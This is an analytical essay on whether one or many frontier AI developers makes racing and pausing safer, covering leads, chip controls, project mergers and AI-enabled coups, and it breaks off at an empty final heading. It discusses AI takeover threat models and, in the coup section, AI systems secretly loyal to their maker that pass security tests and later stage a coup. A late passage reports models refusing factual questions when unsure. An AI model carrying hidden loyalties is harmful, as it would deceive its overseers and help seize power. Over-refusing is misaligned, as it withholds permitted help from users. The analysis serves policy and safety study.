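# One AI developer or many: how the number of rivals affects the race and the chance to slow down

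## What it means for AI development to have one leader or many

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable AI systems. How many there are and how far ahead the leader is may affect how careful each company is and whether any of them can pause. People who study AI risk disagree about whether it is safer to have one clear leader or many rivals of similar strength. They also disagree about whether people would be better off in a world with one very powerful AI system or many.

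Suppose a developer has just built the world's most capable AI system. Its engineers conclude that they need six more months to make it safe, but the nearest rival is only three months behind. If the leader pauses to do this work, the rival will catch up after three months. If the rival skips the safety work, it can deploy its own system three months before the leader is ready. The six-month figure comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which uses it to explain how close competition could leave a leader unable to pause.

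### Race, lead and the option to slow down

A race is a competition to reach some level of AI first, in which competitors can go faster by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and failure means disaster. For example, if one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.2. A team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.3, so it wins despite being less capable because it took less care, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

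In the model, every precaution slows a company down, which is too harsh on real companies. A reply to Addison's 2021 forum question, *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, listed reasons a company has to take care anyway: it wants its AI to do what it is told, it faces legal and reputational risks, and its employees have children. According to the same reply, a great deal depends on how much extra time and computing power safety requires. If safe AI took 1% more training time, perhaps every developer would accept the delay. If it took a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of testing, the prospects would be much worse. Even six months is a long delay for a company with a rival three months behind.

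The lead is the time the second-placed developer would need to reach the first one's present level. The option to slow down is a developer's ability to pause, or go slower, without losing first place to a less careful rival. If the developer in the example had a lead of nine months, it could finish its six months of safety work and still be three months ahead. Its lead is only three months, so it can stay ahead only if the rival is careful too. A rival that also stops for six months of safety work reaches the leader's present level in month three and finishes the work in month nine, three months after the leader, so the leader keeps its lead. The option therefore depends on how the followers behave as well as how far behind they are, which is one reason their number matters. If ten rivals are three months behind, the leader can stop safely only if all ten are careful.

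### Companies, states and AI systems

AI development is unipolar when one actor holds the power that advanced AI gives, and multipolar when several independent actors do. The actors may be companies, states or the AI systems themselves, and development can be unipolar for one type of actor and multipolar for another.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027: a "bipolar" one in which both the United States and China had very powerful AI, and a "unipolar" one in which only the United States and its allies did. In either case, he expected several American companies to have the millions of chips needed for such AI, so even his unipolar world would be multipolar among companies. China has even more developers than the United States. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than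 any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm, and says they compete with one another as fiercely as with foreign rivals. China would still be in the race if one or two of them failed.

A country can have room to slow down even when none of its companies can do so alone. Imagine three companies in one country that are two weeks apart, with the nearest foreign developer three months behind them. None of the three can pause alone for more than two weeks without risking its place. Their government could order all three to stop and would have up to three months before a foreign developer caught up.

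The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will shape the future, or several will, by cooperating and fighting with one another. They tentatively judge that several would be safer. In older discussions, whether to expect one or several usually depended on how fast AI would advance. Addison had for years expected a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump to very powerful AI, and "therefore a unipolar world", because no other system would match the first in time to stop it. A slower takeoff would let several systems develop side by side. Addison thought this might make the technical problem easier and the competition between developers more dangerous.

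The number of AI systems can easily differ from the number of companies. A single company can run thousands of AI agents at once, and Bostrom suggested that, if it helps to have many AI systems, one developer might be the best party to build them because it could keep them balanced in capability. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use, many independent users can run copies of the same system. Those copies share any flaw in its design or training, so they may all fail in the same way, which is known as correlated failure. A count of AI systems is therefore not very informative unless one also knows how different the systems are and who controls them.

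### A single decision-maker and a small ruling group

Bostrom's term for the extreme form of unipolarity is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial allocation.

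The definition doesn't specify who makes the decisions. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if nearly everyone followed it and enforced it on the rest. A singleton could also contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

Whether a small group captures the future is a separate question from whether a singleton forms, because it concerns whose wishes count. A handful of rival dictators, each with a powerful AI, would have captured the future without forming a singleton. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but it would not be ruled by a few. Bostrom points out that a person can consistently oppose rule by a few and still want a singleton to form.

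The argument for a singleton is that some problems need a decision that binds everyone. In an arms race, for example, each side would be better off if all stopped, but no side can safely stop alone. The danger is that a singleton could lack the protections that exist among many states. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy. In Bostrom's account, none of this would work inside a bad singleton, and the whole civilization would go wrong together.

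A company with a nine-month lead is far from being a singleton, since it still has to deal with courts, a government and competitors. But Bostrom thinks a large technological lead is one way a singleton could form, because the leader might use it to stop everyone else from catching up. An agreement among rivals is also a step toward one. A treaty that reliably held every AI developer to a common speed would solve one global coordination problem, and it could leave the signatories independent in everything else.

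### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom divides what is at stake into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems to do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that people and institutions empowered by AI use it for the common good.

Making an AI system obey and ensuring that the right people control it are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. A tyrant could control a perfectly obedient system, and an elected body with the best intentions could have a system that does not do what it is told.

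In the six-month example, the unfinished work is on the control problem, and a longer lead would give the developer time to do it. It would also put more power in the hands of one company, which can make the political problem worse. Much of the disagreement about the number of rivals comes from this conflict, though people do not divide neatly, because each side has arguments about both problems. Those who favor many developers can say that several AI systems might restrain one that escapes control. Those who favor few can say that a small number of powerful actors will find it easier to agree on rules for everybody.

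### The field in December 2026

The frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems and their developers, is largely a contest among three American companies, which Gul names as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow some months behind and have made China a major force in open-weight models. On December 3 the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the proprietary frontier. The real gap may be larger, since companies can have stronger models that they have not released.

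AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The independent research organization METR found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in 2026 as in the preceding year and a half. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) reports that METR attributed almost all of the gain to the use of AI. Linch adds that the research itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on chips and data,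 and AI help with research does not by itself supply more of either.

A lead is a length of time, so if both the leader and its rival begin to work twice as fast, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks, although neither has gained on the other in ability. If safety work also doubles in speed, the leader is no worse off, because it can do as much of that work in six weeks as it previously could in three months. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on safety as well, but warns that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, its three-month lead grows to six months after three months and keeps growing.

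Amodei had this second possibility in mind when he wrote that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help make even smarter ones. Whitfill, replying to him in an online forum, described how a follower could win instead. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a competitor could use GPT-8, once it was on sale, to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. The discussion also covered ways a leader might prevent this, such as keeping its best models for internal use or limiting how much outsiders can run them. Theft of the model's parameters would defeat these measures. Whether AI research lengthens or shortens leads therefore depends a good deal on whether the leader can keep its best system to itself, and a company that sells access to its models has a strong commercial reason not to.

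### Three positions

The first position favors a small field with a clear leader, because only a developer with time to spare can stop and finish its safety work. In the example, its supporters would prefer a nine-month lead to a three-month one.

The second view favors having many developers, so that no company, state or AI system gains power that the others cannot check. Its supporters would want to know who the leader is, and who could stop it if its intentions were bad or its six months of safety work failed.

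The third favors an agreement among the rivals to slow down together, so that the follower waits while the leader works and no rival loses its position. Since July 2026, people in the field have used "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting the speed of frontier progress without halting it.

A person can hold parts of more than one of these views, and an agreement might well be easiest to reach in a small field. The views differ on several questions of fact, including when, if ever, extra rivals make developers less careful, and how much releasing research and model weights adds to the number of rivals. The case for a large field also depends on many AI systems restraining one another, when they might instead fail together or combine against people. The case for an agreement depends on rivals keeping their promises even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and the case for a clear leader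 depends on that leader using its extra time for safety. People also disagree, partly because their values differ, about how much danger from a badly controlled AI system is worth accepting to keep a few people from holding all the power.

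## The case for few developers and a leader with time to spare

People who want a small field with a clear leader rely mainly on an argument that Bostrom made in 2017. A method for controlling an AI system may depend on the system's details, so part of the method may be impossible to invent or install until the rest of the system is highly developed. The developer would then have to stop making the system smarter while it finished that part. As in the six-month example, a developer that stopped in a close race could lose its lead, and perhaps its influence over later events. If enough rivals are near the frontier, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

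Bostrom presents the first step as an assumption. If developers could finish their safety work years in advance, nobody would need to pause at the end, and a close race would do less harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a reason to think that much of the work has to come late. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. This supports a somewhat weaker claim than Bostrom's, since work that is easier with an advanced system may still be possible without one. But either claim gives a developer a reason to save time for the end.

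### The chance that every rival holds back

Finally, the more rivals a leader has, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back while it pauses. Suppose a leader wants to stop for six months, and each rival close enough to overtake it has a 0.9 probability of holding back. If the rivals decide independently, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.9 to the power of the number of rivals, which is 0.81 with two rivals, 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten.

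Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and may answer to the same government. If they all respond to the same evidence in the same way, they will all hold back or all go ahead, and the chance that all hold back stays at 0.9 however many there are. At the other extreme, each of the ten might go ahead in a different tenth of cases, so that at least one always goes ahead.

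| Number of rivals | Chance that all hold back if they decide independently | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.90 |

The calculation also assumes that each company's 0.9 probability of holding back is fixed. A company that expects someone else to go ahead has less reason to wait, so each company may become less careful as the field grows. If ten rivals each held back with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all did so would be about 0.11. It also matters a great deal who the additional rivals are, because one developer that would hold back only half the time lowers the overall chance about as much as six or seven with a probability of 0.9.

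When a leader considers pausing, the only rivals that matter are those close enough to overtake it during the pause. A leader nine months ahead of everyone has no such rivals, even with fifty other companies in the field. A long lead can therefore give the leader the same freedom to pause as a small field, so this argument supports having few developers near the front rather than few overall.

### Safety that makes a system slower or weaker

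Bostrom's second argument concerns safety measures that slow down or limit an AI for as long as they are in use, whereas a pause delays its developer only once. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its developer might have to limit what it can do. In a close race, a developer that accepted such a handicap alone could lose its lead.

How much safety slows the leader matters most when AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Suppose they do all of it, and the safe version works at half the speed of the unsafe one. A leader using the safe version would lose a three-month lead over a rival using the unsafe one in six months, and a nine-month lead in a year and a half. If the safe version were a hundred times slower, the three-month lead would last only about a day longer than if the leader had stopped.

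Bostrom thought the handicap might be temporary, because the leader could use its spare time to find methods that made safe AI as efficient as unsafe AI. If no such methods exist, the leader would have to use the time to reach a global arrangement that kept more efficient but less desirable systems from being launched or winning out, which is much harder than doing a few months of testing.

Whether a small field is needed at all also depends on how many resources it takes to make AI safe. The online summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* includes a self-described very rough draft of a plan for a careful company in first place. According to the plan, if the leader found a safety method that took few resources, it could give the method to its competitors and they would use it, which would lead to many safe systems. If the method took many resources, competitors who were racing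 hard would refuse it, and even the leader could fall behind by devoting too much to safety. The case for few developers is therefore strongest if safety takes a lot of resources.

### When attack is cheaper than defense

Bostrom's third argument would apply even if nobody were racing. At some level of technology, attack may be much cheaper than defense. He imagines that it becomes inexpensive to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors can make the organism, he expects someone to release it eventually, by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or to destroy the world. The same could happen with cyberweapons, drones or something nobody has thought of yet.

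Suppose each holder of such a technology has a 1% chance of releasing it in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% with one holder and about 63% with ten. Bostrom thinks preventing this may take robust global coordination, and that fewer initial holders of advanced AI might find it easier to coordinate.

The argument depends on attack keeping its advantage over defense, but a head start can help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If attackers had received the model on the same day, they could have looked for those bugs too.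 The lead gave defenders time to prepare, but browser makers can repair their software in weeks, and nobody can repair a human body or an ecosystem that quickly.

Bostrom also worries that in a world with many independent actors, owners would have an incentive to keep copying digital minds until one more digital worker earns only what it costs to run, even if those minds can suffer. If one country passed laws to protect them, the work could move abroad, where owners could run the same software more cheaply. A singleton could set a common standard, although that standard might not be a good one.

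### A lead as a budget of time

All but the last of these worries are reasons to treat a lead as time to spend. A developer that is nine months ahead can use those months for pauses, slower systems or help for defenders before a rival catches up. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for avoiding an AI takeover partly by how much time they provide. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and action by the US government one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead of two to nine months. In the fourth of the five plans, the company gives little support, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.

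The roadmap considers a company acting alone with a lead of one to twelve months. Its default plan is for the company to keep advancing its AI systems until they could take over both AI research and the continuing work on safety. The company would then stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The later the pause comes, the more the systems can help with safety research, and the more researchers can learn from studying them. But later systems are also more dangerous, so the company accepts some risk by waiting. It also has to save part of its lead, because the AI systems that take over will need time to proceed carefully. A company with an unusually long lead could add an earlier pause.

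The authors write that an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome of the plan, because a few months is too little time for the work. Extending the lead from three months to nine changes whether the work gets finished only if it takes between three and nine months, and nobody knows whether it does. If the work takes two months, the shorter lead is already enough, and if it takes five years, both are too short. Extra months can still have some value in that case, because unfinished safety work may reduce the risk.

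A pause does not always use up the lead. If a follower advances mainly by copying leaked models and methods, it will slow down when the leader does. The roadmap calls an early slowdown "basically free" in that situation. But the follower could still steal the finished system, so the leader could not count on having any time left at the end.

### Protecting the lead

American developers lead Chinese ones, though estimates of the gap vary. The New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put it at around six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) discussed the possibility that it will reach nine months. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models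 without prudent safety measures, and that governments become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its case deserves some extra scrutiny.

The main policy for protecting the lead is to restrict exports of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run AI. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could rent them in a data center in another country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this loophole (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centers now need a license if they use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also added license requirements for advanced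 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times as much. By 2030 the ratio could rise to 17 or fall to 5, depending mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. An advantage in computing power does not translate directly into a lead in months, and Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier with far fewer chips. Anthropic attributes much of this to smuggled or rented chips and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. It says Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and it wants the US government to punish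 this and help companies detect it.

Security against theft protects the lead more directly. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run the model without repeating the research or training, so a nine-month lead can disappear in a day. A leader that cannot keep its parameters secret has to plan for a much shorter lead than it appears to have.

Chip controls can lengthen the American lead over China, but they don't widen the gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To use the national lead to spend more time on safety, the government would have to slow all the American companies together, the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down, or they would have to combine into a single project.

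### Merging the projects

A merger would remove the nearest rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if the United States and its allies had only one AGI project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to it.

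A single project would have no domestic companies to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race one another and good regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make companies safer, through incentives that a single project would lose. Competing companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

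The effect on rivalry with China is harder to predict. If the American companies pooled their chips, they could move faster and gain a longer lead, which they could later use to pause. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China could respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Government leaders who have justified the merger as a way to beat China may also find it harder to stop at the critical moment, even if they have more time.

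A single project would have fewer systems to secure and would probably get more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing AI than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

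They consider the overall effect very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power and make it easier for a small group to seize control. They say they would be wrong if it is possible to secure one project but not several, if regulation fails to restrain separate companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond, a possibility made more serious by Rhodium Group's estimate of a sixfold gap in computing power. They also put the probability of disaster from badly aligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still favor a merger, because each separate project that builds a superintelligence adds another chance of losing control of it.

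Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think rising training costs and governments' desire for control will lead to a merger anyway. High costs favor fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. A government could also work through contracts with several companies, as it does with weapons. Hadshar and Davidson also describe two intermediate designs. In one, a central project trains and tests the basic models, then shares models near the frontier with several companies, which adapt and sell them. In the other, the companies stay separate but need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable system. The second design could allow a domestic pause without a merger.

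An international project would go further, because it could include foreign rivals. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether governments should develop AGI together and what the best feasible version would look like. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar discussed a coalition led by the United States and modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Such a coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. Its members would still have to worry about their lead over China unless China joined, in which case the project would be as much an agreement among rivals as a merger.

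### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A company with a nine-month lead can use the time for safety, new products or getting further ahead. The roadmap assumes a company whose leaders are willing to slow down for several months, but it expects real companies to behave much less reasonably than it recommends. Greenblatt's fourth plan addresses the possibility that a company might give its safety team almost nothing.

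Governments may be no more willing than companies to use a lead to slow down. In the 2028 scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is still growing. Anthropic says this lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI, and it expects companies to face less pressure to cut corners. But if the United States were using much of the lead to slow down, the lead would be shrinking. In September, Amodei proposed using some of it to slow progress, which at least shows that a company near the front can ask for this.

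Supporters of a clear leader can reply that a lead makes safety possible but does not guarantee it. If rivals are a week behind, even a company that wants to stop cannot do so alone and stay in front. If the lead is long, employees, customers and legislators can demand a pause, and the company cannot answer that a competitor would immediately take its place. Only the leader needs to be careful in such a field. If each developer has a 90% chance of being careful, a leader with no close rivals would stop nine times out of ten. With ten close rivals, all eleven developers would have to stop, and if they decided independently, this would happen less than a third of the time. The reply's weakness is that safety then depends on one company's judgment, and if that company is careless, no rival is close enough to affect the outcome.

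A company could also stop without having a lead. In what the roadmap calls "self-immolation", the company would let its rivals overtake it, put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever was then ahead. Its sacrifice would also show governments that it took the danger seriously. The idea challenges Bostrom's assumption that a developer needs to stay in front to influence what happens. The roadmap says that chief executives probably wouldn't allow it and that the new leader might not use the research, but adds that the second objection is convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead.

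### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Speeding up to gain a lead can also leave less time to prepare for dangerous AI. Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous level of AI in month 21 and its rival in month 24, which gives the leader three months for safety work. If the leader speeds up and arrives in month 15 while the rival keeps its old pace, the leader will have nine months. But if the rival speeds up by the same amount and arrives in month 18, the leader will again have three months, and both will have reached the dangerous level six months earlier, with less time for research and legislation beforehand.

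If the leader keeps its pace and someone slows the rival so that it arrives in month 30, the leader has nine months to spare and no danger comes sooner. This is the best argument for chip controls as a safety measure. Rhodium Group says Anthropic and others hold that the United States can accept limits on its own speed only if China slows down as well. In practice, however, US policy has combined controls to slow China, starting in October 2022, with efforts to help American companies reach AGI, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

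China may also respond to the controls. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that tighter controls would only make China self-sufficient sooner. Anthropic replies that China was already spending enormous sums on its chip industry before the controls began, and that its chipmakers remain far behind. That is fair about the past, but Rhodium Group's figures for 2030 show how much still depends on whether Chinese production grows.

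A more dangerous response would be for China to attack. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". If China's leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American projects while they still could. Anthropic expects the opposite, that a large lead would deter aggression and make China more willing to cooperate on safety. China's reaction would probably depend on what it thought the United States meant to do with the lead. A lead that grows every year, as in Anthropic's preferred scenario, is more threatening than a temporary one used to make time for safety testing.

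Bauschard also questions how much a lead in models matters, since one country might have the best model while another has more factories, robots and drones. A small disadvantage in models therefore need not mean military defeat. If that is right, the United States could safely slow down by more than its lead in models, because losing first place for a few months would not be a catastrophe. Amodei disagrees, and thinks that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He fears that if China took the lead, it could dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

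## The case for many developers

People who favor many developers worry about what a leader might do with its power. OpenAI was founded partly in response to this worry. Its founders announced in December 2015 that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that they wanted to spread it as broadly and evenly as they safely could (MIT Technology Review, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "we think probably many is good." Altman argued that humanity can contain its villains because most people are good, and he thought many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If one system were vastly more powerful than the rest, he reasoned, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a villain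 got hold of it.

Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quoted this interview and disagreed. He thought that if AI improved slowly, many systems of similar ability would probably appear, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. But in that case, ordinary institutions could also cope with a dominant company. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and a government could break up any company that grew too strong. If AI improved very fast, giving everyone an AI would not help, because there would be little time between the first useful system and systems that nobody controlled. In both cases, he thought the benefit was too small to justify letting the world's most careless developer set the pace.

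Alexander also considered a case between the two, in which AI quickly becomes more powerful than the US military but still obeys its owners. He agreed that a villain would then be a real danger, but took this as a reason not to give the villain everyone's research. He relies on the government to break up a monopoly, which assumes that the government will not abuse AI itself.

### Seizing power without accomplices

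A ruler today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people in such positions have prevented nuclear wars, allowed the Berlin Wall to open and saved lives during the Holocaust. A ruler with an army of robots would no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse orders.

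Buterin adds that even despots used to have limited attention, so their opponents could regroup somewhere distant. When he wrote, OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. He feared that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control an entire country. If AI could also interpret everything that surveillance collected, such a regime might last forever.

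*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the political argument in detail. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, because AI could do the work that plotters have always needed accomplices for. The group might take over the existing armed forces, remove the checks on an office it already holds, or build its own force. The paper describes several ways AI could help, and having several developers with comparable systems would hinder some of them more than others.

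A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single system runs everything. This is a fairly weak protection against a president who wants obedient AI, because the president can choose the supplier most willing to provide it. Having several developers probably helps more because they can sell good AI to everyone else. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, a podcast host, Hadshar favored ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best systems. A court or legislature could then use AI to find out what the president was doing.

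The head of an AI company could also build systems that are secretly loyal to their maker. Such a system might pass every security test, go into the army's robots and later carry out a coup. If it helped design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. With only one developer, the robots and any AI that inspected them would come from the same company. With several, the army could buy from more than one and use one company's AI to inspect another's. The plotters would then have to corrupt several companies or succeed with only part of the army, though a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene.

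Finally, a few people in a company or government could have sole access to the most capable AI. They could use it to break into computers, design weapons, plan strategy and win over the public. They might gain influence for months before anyone recognized a coup. Rivals with comparable systems make the most difference in this case, because the group's targets could defend themselves with AI about as good as the group's.

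This works only if the rivals are close behind. Fifty companies two years behind would offer little protection against a leader that turned to crime. So a nine-month lead would let a careful company stop for six months of safety work, but it would also give a group inside that company nine months in which nobody could match its AI.

A coup of this kind could also make AI harder to control. Plotters who had replaced people with AI would have few people left to watch it, so a system with its own aims could more easily take power from them.

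In 2015 Alexander thought rule by a human was far less frightening than extinction. He would have preferred constitutional government to a world run by Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, but the prospect of Page's rule did not frighten him much. Buterin also takes extinction seriously, but he worries that putting AI under central control might reduce the risk of extinction while raising the risk of permanent totalitarianism. If the totalitarianism were permanent, humanity could never correct the mistake, so the comparison is much closer than Alexander's example suggests.

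### Defense that does not depend on a central authority

Buterin's alternative is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. Air filters have already slowed the spread, and the virus dies out even though only about 60% of people follow the basic precautions.

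This is partly an answer to Bostrom's argument that a technology which makes attack much easier than defense is safer when few people have it. Buterin agrees that spreading such technology without improving defenses would be dangerous. He expects it to lead either to a catastrophe or to someone who offers protection and then rules permanently. He would rather make defense easier, so that it matters less how many people can attack. He compares this to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a very decentralized government among powerful neighbors.

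In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) admires the idea but doubts that it is enough. There may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. If so, Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that. He also notes that markets tend to supply too little safety. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, kept almost none of the value they created. Buterin wants public funding for defensive technology, but a company racing to build AI still has more money than a charity that makes air filters.

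Buterin distrusts central control because danger often comes from the center. He notes that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and that governments will probably exempt their own militaries from any safety law they pass. A national AI project run for security reasons would be especially exposed to this problem.

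He still wants a way to slow everyone down. His first choice is to make people who use, provide or build AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that were not enough, he would fit industrial AI chips with hardware that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so nobody could exempt a favored company or army. He would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

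Such a system would remove one of the main objections to having many developers. Ten developers would all stop together, even if some were careless. But every major chipmaker would have to install the hardware first, and the three bodies would then hold a good deal of central power. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, since he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later. He still prefers it to the proposal that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then force limits on China, which he thinks could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralization.

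Buterin found some support for his views in nine small social media polls in 2023. He asked whether people would rather see one organization monopolize AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. Nielsen replied that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control. The polls also did not offer a choice between a delay and many competing developers, so they support slowing down by agreement at least as strongly as they support having many developers.

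### Many attempts at making AI safe

If only one project builds advanced AI, everyone depends on its choice of safety method, its security and the judgment of the people who run it. A failure in any of these affects the whole world, and no other project can take over. Several developers can try different methods, and all of them can later adopt the one that works best.

Suppose each project's method has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.2%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 83%. Five projects are therefore far safer than one if the others can contain a failure and learn from it, but far more dangerous if one failed system can destroy everyone.

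People can survive and study most of today's failures, so variety is valuable now. It will become less valuable, and possibly harmful, when people might not survive a single failure. The five methods are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because developers read the same research and hire one another's staff.

Rivals can find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Researchers inside a single project could run the same tests, but they would have to report bad results to the managers who wanted to release the model. A rival isn't under that pressure, though it has a reason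 to exaggerate the faults it finds.

### How much first place is worth

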